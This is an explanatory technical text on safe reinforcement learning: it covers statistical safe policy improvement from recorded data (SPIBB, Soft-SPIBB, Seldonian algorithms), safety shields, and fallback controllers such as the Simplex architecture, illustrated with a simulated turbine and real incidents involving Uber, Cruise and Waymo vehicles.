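*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes reviewing a new policy in two stages. The policy would first run in "shadow mode", where it receives live sensor data and the system logs its choices and compares them with the existing controller's, without acting on them. It would then control a small, non-critical part of the data centre under supervision. Shadow mode carries no risk, but it tests the policy only in situations that the existing controller brings about. It would not reveal, for example, that the new policy would let a room heat up and then react badly to the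 heat.

Once a policy is running, nobody corrects it until the round ends. If it fails with probability p per episode and a round lasts n episodes, the expected number of failures before the next update is np. A policy that fails in 2% of episodes will fail 10 times on average in a round of 500. Rounds of 50 episodes would reduce this to one, but each update would then have a tenth as much new data.

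Starting each round with a short trial helps mainly against very bad policies. In 20 supervised episodes, a policy that fails 20% of the time has a 99% chance of failing at least once. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of completing the trial without a failure, in which case it would run for the rest of the round.

In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) studied how to get more useful data from each round. If every policy stays close to the old records, the new records add little information. They therefore trained ten policies at a time and rewarded nine of them for leading to different states. All ten then collected data in a simulated industrial plant.

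In one experiment, the plant's operating cost (the negative of the reward) fell from 216.5 in the initial data to 182.7 after four rounds. Without the reward for variety, it fell to 188.9. These figures cover only the one policy that was not rewarded for being different. They leave out the other nine, which ran on the plant for just as long and would account for 90% of the exposure to risk in a real plant.

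A fixed rule kept this experiment safe by holding three plant variables between 30 and 70. The rule works only if the designers know how each action changes these variables and the relationship is linear. In another experiment, Najib and colleagues penalized actions that would have been unlikely in the records. As the records became more varied, more actions counted as likely, so the restriction weakened from round to round. Variety in the data is not evidence that an action is safe, so this kind of safeguard could let the policies gradually become unsafe.

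### From recorded data to live learning

Developers can also let the agent continue learning online, updating its policy as it acts. The agent then explores again, starting from value estimates that may be too high or too low. If it estimates that an untried action is worth 15 when the action is really worth 0, it has to take the action and do the damage to discover the error.

Cautious value estimates can also make an agent perform worse as it learns. Suppose the usual action is worth 10, but a cautious method has estimated its value at 4. The agent tries another action, correctly learns that it is worth 6, and switches to it. Its performance falls from 10 to 6 and stays there until it tries the usual action again often enough to correct the old estimate.

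Letting the agent depart further from the recorded actions, so that it can explore, adds to the risk. Choi and colleagues' results show how badly a policy can do when it relies on value estimates too far from the data. Their agents never received new data. An online agent would correct some of the errors, but only after acting on them.

It is much less clear how large the fall is in practice and how many violations come with it. Najib and colleagues warn that the way existing methods explore during this step raises safety problems, but they do not measure them. Chemingui and colleagues tested only finished policies in their comparison and left the move to online learning under a cost limit to future work. A developer could keep the offline policy as a fallback during this phase if there is good evidence that it is safe in the states where it would have to take over.

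## Can recorded data show that a new policy is no worse than the old one?

An operator who replaces a working controller with a learned policy wants some assurance that the change won't make things worse. In safe policy improvement, an algorithm has to provide this assurance from recorded data alone. The new policy π must satisfy

$$P\big(J(\pi)\;\ge\; J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

where J is again the expected total reward, also called the return, π_b is the baseline policy, ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the baseline's return is 0.4, ζ is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the new policy must have a return of at least 0.3 with a probability of at least 95%.

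This probability refers to the random variation in the data collected, not to the chance that a particular episode goes well. Of every 100 data sets that the baseline might have produced, on average no more than five may lead the algorithm to choose a policy with a return below 0.3.

### Reweighting old episodes

Estimating a policy's return from another policy's records is known as off-policy evaluation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this by importance sampling, which gives a recorded episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The weight of an episode with T steps is

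$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

and the estimated return is the average of each episode's return times its weight. Suppose a helicopter's baseline policy climbs with a probability of 50% and the new policy would climb with a probability of 60%. Each recorded climb then multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each recorded descent multiplies it by 0.8.

The estimate is correct on average if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If it never takes one of them, episodes with that action are missing from the records and in effect count as zero. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing episodes make the estimate too low, which is a cautious error. If the numbers were penalties instead of returns, they would make untried actions look harmless.

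The algorithm uses the records in three steps:

1. It searches one fifth of the episodes for a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
2. It uses the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
3. If the bound reaches the level that the user requires, it outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the baseline.

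Only one candidate policy is tested, because testing many would make it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the bound. One holds for any distribution of returns but is very cautious. In a simulation of 100,000 trials, it was never wrong, although its permitted error rate was 5%. This caution wastes data because good candidates also fail the test. The other two, Student's t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, give tighter bounds but rely on approximations, so their true error rate can exceed δ. All three assume that the environment still behaves as it did when the baseline collected the data, so a change such as a worn rotor could invalidate the result.

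The method's main weakness is that the weights vary more as episodes get longer. Even if every episode had a return of exactly 1, the estimate would be uncertain because the weights differ between episodes. With the probabilities from the helicopter example at every step, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 48 episodes of 10 steps, 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 255,000 episodes of 200 steps. For a drone that receives a hundred commands per second, 200 steps last two seconds.

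### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this exponential growth with an algorithm called SPIBB. It changes the baseline policy only where the records contain enough evidence:

1. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state.
2. It builds a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies.
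3. Wherever an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the baseline does.
4. The algorithm gives the remaining probability in each state to the action that looks best in the model.

For example, the baseline might choose among four actions with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. After 100 visits to the state, the counts are likely to be about 70, 20, 8 and 2. With a threshold of 10, the new policy has to keep the baseline's 8% and 2% for the two rare actions, but it can move the other 90% to whichever common action has the higher estimated value. The algorithm cannot favour rarely tried actions, so it avoids the errors that other batch learners make by overestimating those actions' values.

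The new policy also cannot avoid a rarely tried action. If the 2% action crashed the helicopter both times it was tried, the new policy still takes it 2% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant has not been proven safe, but it was safer than the original in most of their experiments.

### Results in the worst runs

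A method that usually improves on the baseline can still produce a terrible policy from an unlucky data set. Laroche and colleagues therefore repeated each of their small experiments 100,000 times with new random data and also reported the average return over the worst 1% of runs.

One experiment used a grid of 25 squares in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner. Each move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. An ordinary batch learner, which optimised its policy using the model, beat the baseline on average. But in its worst 1% of runs it did far worse than the baseline, sometimes even with very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learner overestimated these actions when those few results happened to be good.

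SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below when the threshold was low and the data contained only 10 episodes. A method that subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions had an excellent average return but some catastrophic runs when data were scarce. It was also hard to tune. A penalty weight of 0.003 worked well, but at 0.002 the method behaved like the ordinary learner, and at 0.004 the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of going to the goal. The importance-sampling method was nearly safe but remained far from the best policy.

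When a random policy collected the data instead of the baseline, the ordinary learner became safe with 100 episodes because the data were more varied. Collecting such data on a real machine, however, would require acting at random. With the random data, SPIBB was no longer completely safe for thresholds up to 10 and at most 20 episodes.

A second experiment used a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. An episode ended with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flew too fast. Position and speed vary continuously, so the helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same state. Laroche and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a score that adds up how close the current state is to each recorded state where the same action was taken. They trained neural networks on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps and repeated the experiment 300 times. The standard algorithm DQN did worse than the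 baseline on average and got the worst possible score in its worst 10% of runs. With SPIBB's restriction, the average improved at any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs improved at thresholds of 8 or more.

The proof requires a finite number of states, so it does not apply to the helicopter. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends this kind of theory to neural networks with learned models. But its agent learns while acting and keeps each update close to the current policy, so the result doesn't help an operator who wants an answer from records alone.

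### How many observations the proof needs

The proof does cover the grid experiment, but only with an enormous amount of data. Earlier work by Marek Petrik and colleagues implies that an ordinary batch learner is safe, in the sense defined above, if the number of observations of every action in every state is at least

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

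where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return and γ is the discount factor. For the grid, there are 25 states and 4 actions, γ is 0.95 and V_max is 1. With ζ at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. The grid has 100 combinations of state and action, so the records would need at least 820 million steps, even if the baseline tried every combination equally often.

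SPIBB does not need this many observations everywhere, because it can copy the baseline where data are scarce. But the guarantee still depends on the threshold, and its formula has a constant of 32 instead of 8. The table shows the loss the proof permits in the grid at different thresholds. Users may subtract the learned model's predicted gain, which is at most 1, from this loss.

| Threshold | Permitted loss |
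|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. Returns in the grid cannot be negative, so no policy's return can fall more than 0.4 below the baseline's. A permitted loss of 128 therefore rules out no policy, so the evidence that SPIBB is reliable comes from the repeated simulations. An operator with one machine and one data set cannot repeat the experiment 100,000 times to choose a threshold.

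Part of the problem is that the formula allows for any action leading to any state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove the term 2^|S| by treating each step as a series of choices between two outcomes. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. In the grid, their tightest bound let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data for the same permitted loss. But with 100 states, 4 actions and a δ of 10%, the proof still requires over 10 million observations of each action in each state, which they call "infeasible in practice".

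SPIBB also requires the baseline's probabilities, which nobody can write down if the baseline is a doctor or a human pilot. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in the records. In their experiments this reduced performance only slightly, but it adds another term to the permitted loss. For a problem the size of the grid, reducing this term alone to 0.1 would take about 25 million recorded episodes, with a 10% chance of error from the estimate.

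### The gap in Soft-SPIBB's proof

A fixed threshold treats an action with nine observations very differently from one with ten. In 2019 Kimia Nadjahi and colleagues proposed a gradual version, Soft-SPIBB, which lets the policy change everywhere but limits the changes in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The uncertainty e shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so the new policy can change the probabilities of well-tested actions more than those of rare ones. Nadjahi and colleagues presented a proof that the algorithm was safe, and two later works repeated the claim.

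*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on an assumption that is often false. It requires the uncertainty at the next step to be, on average, less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty. In the paper's counterexample, a single action leads to one of several states with equal probability. With four such states and 100 records of the action, each state appears about 25 times. Having a quarter of the observations doubles the uncertainty, but with γ at 0.95 the assumption allows an increase of only about 5%. Two possible next states are enough to violate the assumption whenever γ is above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random test problems that Nadjahi's group had used and found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

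Their repair adds a condition. In every state, the new policy must prefer actions that, judging by the recorded returns, are on average at least as good as the baseline's. With this condition, they prove that the loss is at most

$$\zeta=\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward. The proof assumes that the recorded returns for each action are independent, which is not true of overlapping parts of one long run.

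Scholl and colleagues then tested whether the guarantee is useful. In their test problem, Wet Chicken, a boat earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions, and the baseline's return is 29.5. They set ε to 0.01, which permits a loss of 8 and so guarantees a return of 21.5, slightly more than the 20.7 from acting completely at random.

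SPIBB with a fixed threshold could not be included in the comparison. The paper reports that it would need a threshold of about 1.8 million for the same guarantee, although its formula gives about 2.1 million for the stated δ of 5%. SPIBB would therefore have copied the baseline unless the records contained far more than 10 million steps. The table shows the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs for the repaired algorithm and for DUIPI, which lowers an action's estimated value according to its estimated uncertainty.

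| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Same, with a tighter error estimate | DUIPI | Return that DUIPI predicts as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With half a million steps, DUIPI found a much better policy and predicted a minimum return well above the baseline's. But this minimum isn't proven, because DUIPI assumes its value estimates follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them. All the limits held in every run, which suggests they are still too conservative.

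A separate comparison used settings chosen for performance. Among the SPIBB-type algorithms, a version without any proof had the best results in the worst 1% of runs. The original Soft-SPIBB, whose proof had failed, also did slightly better than the repaired version. An algorithm with a flawed proof can still perform well, but the proof no longer gives a reason to trust it on a machine where nobody has tested it.

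### Sharing data between similar states

Engineers' existing knowledge can also reduce the amount of data needed. If the chance of slipping on an icy grid is the same on every square, ten observations on each of 20 squares provide 200 observations of one probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) extends SPIBB to pool the counts in this way. The user must state which probabilities are equal but does not need to know their values. The algorithm can also discard an action before seeing any data if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action.

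On a grid task and a game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reached a given performance with less than a hundredth of the data. But with pooling, a wrong estimate affects many states. In three of the five test problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and the losses were larger than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 observations reduced this problem in rock-paper-scissors.

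Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss stayed within the permitted amount, but this is weak reassurance because the permitted loss was about 2,895 in the simulated taxi problem. Pooling also makes the guarantee depend on the user's knowledge. If one square is more slippery than the others, the algorithm will count hundreds of observations for that square, though possibly none are relevant.

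### A higher return can hide more harm

Even with unlimited data, safe policy improvement guarantees only that the average return will not fall much below the baseline's. The return can rise while crashes become more common, as with the delivery drone that earned more by flying faster. And if the baseline already crashes on one flight in ten, a new policy that crashes just as often can also meet this guarantee.

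Repeated improvements weaken the guarantee further. If each new policy becomes the next baseline, the permitted losses add up. With a ζ of 0.1, three rounds could lower the return from 0.4 to 0.1 without any round breaking its guarantee. The method that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015 can avoid this, because the user sets the required return and can keep it the same in every round. The chance of at least one failure still grows with each round. With a δ of 5% and independent errors, it can reach 40% after ten rounds.

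### Testing for harm directly

Instead of testing the return, an algorithm can test a separate measure of harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. If π_D is the policy that the algorithm produces from the data D, the algorithm must satisfy

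$$P\big(g(\pi_D)\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

It then looks for the highest return within this constraint. The user only needs to recognise harm in an episode, for instance by marking the episode 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. The algorithm's designer does the statistical work. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), a later paper by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, presents the framework as a general way to specify and regulate undesirable behaviour in machine learning.

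The 2017 paper tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the dose of insulin before meals, and the harm was hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that caused more hypoglycaemia than the initial treatment, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Each episode lasted one day and contained only a few doses, which probably explains why the algorithm needed much less data than it would for a drone.

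The reinforcement learning version uses

$$g(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_b)$$

where J_c is again the expected cost. It would reject a drone policy that earns more but crashes more often, provided the records contained enough evidence. But the comparison is still with the baseline. If the initial treatment causes hypoglycaemia on one day in ten, so may the new one.

The framework also allows an absolute limit, such as g(π) = J_c(π) − d with a fixed budget d. If the algorithm finds no policy that passes, keeping the baseline isn't necessarily safe, because the baseline may exceed the limit too. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address harms the user never thought of.

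### Removing risky actions before learning

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and puts no limit on how unsafe the new policy may be. They add a shield, which is a rule that removes actions judged too risky. The user has to say which states are unsafe, which states are the target and which transitions between states are possible. The algorithm then works as follows:

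1. It uses the recorded counts to calculate a range for the probability of each transition.
2. For each action, it assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. It forbids the action if this chance exceeds a limit θ.
4. It removes the forbidden actions from the baseline as well, then runs SPIBB with the actions that remain.

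Unlike the previous methods, this one can correct a harmful baseline. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a stated probability, and when they do, every action the shield allows is within the limit.

The limit applies to one action at a time and does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose θ is 20% and an action has a 10% chance of causing an accident but otherwise leaves the agent completely safe. The shield allows this action at every step, because the agent *could* act safely from then on. An agent that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of an accident, so θ does not limit the risk of a whole episode.

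Galesloot and colleagues ran their method 1,000 times on each of four simulated problems. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the average return of the worst 1% of runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it, at every size of data set. On a frozen lake with holes, neither method reached the goal with small data sets, but the shielded agent almost always avoided the holes. On random problems with traps, even the shielded policies had slightly negative average returns when data were scarce, which means some of them fell into traps.

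The guarantee requires much more data than these gains suggest. The random problems have about 800 transition probabilities, and Galesloot and colleagues allow a 10% chance that at least one of the ranges is wrong. Each range then extends about 0.70 on either side of the estimate after 10 observations, 0.22 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000. If an action could lead to a trap but has not done so in 100 recorded attempts, the worst-case risk is still at least 22%, above their 20% limit.

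In some states, every action may fail the test. The proof assumes that this never happens. When it does, the algorithm allows the action that comes closest to the limit, along with any others that are nearly as good. This may well be the most sensible choice, but the agent then acts without the guarantee in states where the data cannot show that any action is safe.

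## When can a fallback policy prevent harm?

Galesloot and colleagues' shield allows an action if the agent could still act safely afterwards. A trusted fallback policy goes further by taking control when the learning policy becomes too risky. This gives the agent more freedom than a permanent limit would, but the fallback has to take over while harm can still be avoided.

### Grades of danger

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues asked how an agent could explore an industrial plant without damaging it. They called a step fatal if its reward was below a safety threshold, and graded each state by what could still happen from it.

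| Grade | Definition | Helicopter example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No action is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state | Hovering high above the ground |
| Critical | Some action is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state, but a policy exists that is sure to avoid fatal steps | Diving with just enough height to pull out |
| Supercritical | No policy can guarantee that a fatal step never occurs | Diving too low and too fast |

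Supercritical states are unrecoverable, so the agent must never enter one. It may enter a critical state if the fallback policy can return it to a safe state without a fatal step. These definitions count every outcome with a probability above zero. If every action had even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, every state would be supercritical, so the definitions suit systems whose behaviour is predictable or has firm limits.

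### A turbine that looks safe

Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a simulated gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or keep it. If f′ is the new fuel level and h the current humming, the new humming and the reward are

$$h'=\max\Big(2f'h,\;\frac{f'}{5}\Big),\qquad r=4f'^2-\Big(\frac{h'-f'/5}{5}\Big)^2$$

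A reward below −1 is fatal. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 4, the reward is about 2.66, higher than the optimal policy's average of 1.166, but every possible sequence of actions leads to a fatal reward within two steps. Even the fastest retreat, lowering the fuel both times, gives rewards of 1.13 and then −2.04. A fallback policy that takes over in this state therefore cannot prevent a fatal reward.

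The turbine becomes unrecoverable much earlier. Strong humming shrinks only when the fuel level is below 0.5, and getting from 0.9 down to 0.5 takes eight steps. These steps multiply the humming by 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0, or about 9.8. At a fuel level of 0.5, a humming above about 7.17 is fatal. At a fuel level of 0.9, the turbine is therefore unrecoverable once the humming exceeds about 0.73.

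| Humming at fuel level 0.9 | Reward now | Worst reward during the fastest retreat | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.23 | −0.83 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 3.23 | −1.10 | No |
| 4 | 2.66 | −60 | No |

Someone who watched only the reward could not tell the first two states apart.

### Maximising the worst reward

Many plants already have a simple controller that can serve as the fallback policy. Where none exists, the agent has to learn one, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward. It would prefer rewards of 3, 3 and −2 to rewards of 1, 1 and 1, although the −2 would wreck the turbine. Hans and colleagues therefore change the equation that defines an action's value:

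$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\;\min\Big[r(s,a,s'),\;\max_{a'}Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

The value is now the worst reward still to come if the agent takes action a and then does its best to avoid low rewards. The inner minimum takes the lower of the immediate reward and the worst later one, and the outer minimum takes the worst possible next state s′. In the turbine, at a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 0.70, lowering the fuel has a value of −0.83. The fallback policy always picks the action with the highest value.

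The agent also needs a safety function, which estimates the worst reward it could get if it tries an action once and then switches to the fallback policy. The agent tries an action only if this estimate is above the threshold. To keep the estimates close to known data, it explores gradually. The starting state has level 0, and each new state the agent discovers by trying an action is one level higher than the previous state. The agent tries every action that seems safe at one level before going on to the next.

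Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the fallback was a given controller that raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it above that, which is the fastest possible retreat at high fuel levels. In the second, the agent learned the fallback from 324 steps recorded by a teacher. Both experiments covered large parts of the state space without a fatal step.

The agent explored a smaller area with the learned fallback. Hans and colleagues explain that the teacher's record was short, so the learned fallback was not as safe as possible and the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily early. The two experiments also used different methods to plan routes to unexplored states, so the fallback may not account for the whole difference. The data were still good enough for one standard algorithm to learn the optimal policy in both cases. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes the general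 point that a less effective fallback has to intervene more often and confines the system to a smaller set of states.

### Is safe exploration "basically solved"?

Hans and colleagues write that with a safety function and a fallback policy, "safe exploration is basically solved". This follows if both components are correct and the agent starts in a safe state, because every action it tries then leaves it somewhere the fallback can recover from. Most of the difficulty is in getting the components right. They concede that engineers can hardly specify a safety function in advance, so the agent has to learn one while it explores. It must extrapolate to do this, because it can never visit a supercritical state.

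Small errors in extrapolation can be fatal. During the fastest retreat from a fuel level of 0.9, the worst reward is −0.34 if the humming starts at 0.60 and −0.57 if it starts at 0.65. A straight line through these two results predicts −0.998 for a humming of 0.74, just inside the limit, but the true value is −1.05, which is outside it. Hans and colleagues fitted quadratic functions instead of straight lines. In their simulator, the worst reward near the limit happens to be an exact quadratic function of the humming, but this may not hold for a real turbine.

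The simulator also has only two state variables and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues had not yet tried a real plant. The open questions they list include random systems, systems with many variables, and how large the safety function's errors are. Their two components reduce safe exploration to two hard problems but don't solve either in general.

Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, do without a safety function that covers all states. Their agent looks for temporary backups as it goes, using upper and lower limits on how it might move, but they assume it has some ability to sense fatal states ahead. Their simpler algorithm avoided danger in a simulated quadrotor task but was not enough for more complex dynamics.

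### Four ways a fallback can fail

A fallback policy prevents harm only if the system recognises the danger, the fallback takes control in time, it can recover from the state the system is in by then, and nothing stops it from acting.

An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 recognised the danger too late to stop. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph and had about 113 metres left. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it treated her as a new object after each change and lost track of her path. It recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. At the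 car's initial speed, that left about 24 metres, while stopping takes about 29 metres at a typical hard deceleration of 7 m/s². *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) criticises many fallback designs for assuming perfect fault detection.

Even when a system recognises the danger, a short delay can make the fallback useless. In the turbine, the humming grows by 80% per step at a constant fuel level of 0.9. The fallback can still recover from a humming of 0.58, but if the handover takes one step, the humming reaches 1.04 and the turbine is lost. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a real handover that came just in time. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and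 the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of its fall, it would have hit the ground in under four more seconds.

A fallback policy that takes over in time may still be unable to recover. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, simulated a four-legged robot on rough ground with unexpected ice. The robot fell with one existing fallback design and hit an obstacle with another. They warn that such designs assume the fallback controller is safe, which may not be true when conditions differ too much from its model.

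Finally, something may stop the fallback from acting. Hard braking in the last 1.2 seconds before the Uber car's crash could have softened the impact. But Uber's system disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and Uber had designed its own software not to brake hard just to soften a crash. The only fallback left was the human operator, who was looking down. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the system was not designed to alert her. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

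The restrictions were partly meant to prevent erratic braking, and false alarms are a real problem. If a monitor checks a drone 100 times per second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, it interrupts the flight every ten seconds on average. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. The designers of Auto GCAS block it during landings and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. These exceptions prevent the fallback itself from causing harm, but they leave the pilot without its protection while they apply.

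### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to combine an untrusted controller with a fallback. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove this for a fast one. They can still use the fast program's output if a simple check confirms that it is in order and contains exactly the original items. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, they use the slow program's output instead.

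Checking a robot's action is harder because nobody may know what the correct action is. Simplex instead checks whether the fallback could still cope with the result:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{new}} & \text{if } F(x,u_{\text{new}})\in S\\[2pt] u_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x is the current state, u_new is the untrusted controller's action, u_safe is the fallback's action, and F predicts the next state. S is a set of harmless states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. If the system starts in S, it stays there, because the action taken, whether u_new or u_safe, leads to another state in S. This holds however bad the untrusted controller is, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the proof. But the proof requires F and S to be correct.

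At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 0.5, the turbine is still recoverable. If the agent chooses to keep the fuel at that level, F predicts a humming of 0.9, above the limit of 0.73, so the fallback lowers the fuel instead. A monitor that checked only the current state would allow the agent's action and switch to the fallback one step too late.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, left out this prediction when they used Simplex on a real Furuta pendulum, because computing time was limited. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable states was very cautious, and they saw no failures, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies. To protect the fallback from the neural network, they ran the two in separate virtual machines, and a monitor checked every two milliseconds the pendulum's state and whether the network was still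 delivering commands on time.

Mao and colleagues use Simplex while an agent learns on a real four-legged robot. The agent controls the robot within an inner region. At the edge of this region, a controller based on a physical model takes over and steers the robot back. The gap between the inner region and the true safety limit allows for delays. For example, suppose the robot may tilt by at most 10 degrees and the handover to the fallback starts at 6. If the robot is tipping at 50 degrees per second and the handover takes 40 milliseconds, it will reach 8 degrees before the fallback acts.

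Each time the fallback takes over, it updates its model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new controller. The agent also learns from records of these rescues. After about five minutes of learning on the real robot, the agent could keep the robot safe with the fallback switched off. In the simulated test with ice, the robot completed the course in 45 seconds with this method and in 56 seconds with the fallback alone. However, Mao and colleagues report only one outcome per method, not a failure rate. Their proof also assumes a limit on the error of the fallback's model. They acknowledge that this limit may not hold in conditions such as snow squalls, and add a mechanism that estimates the error and tries to compensate for it.

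The agent's freedom under Simplex depends on how large a set S the engineers can certify. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges S for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers.

### When stopping is not safe

For a slow robot, the fallback can be to stop. The rover in Nesti and colleagues' second experiment did this when a cardboard box suddenly landed in front of it. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in a clear area. The fallback then has to keep flying the aircraft, and it can do so only until the fuel runs out. For a spacecraft, they suggest moving to a safe orbit.

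The right fallback for a car depends on the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged the person along, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software could make the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

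Two years later, in December 2025, stopping was the problem when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests came at once that some responses were late, which added to the congestion. Waymo's system had coped with smaller power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. A fallback that is safe for one car can therefore be dangerous when the same event triggers it in a whole fleet.

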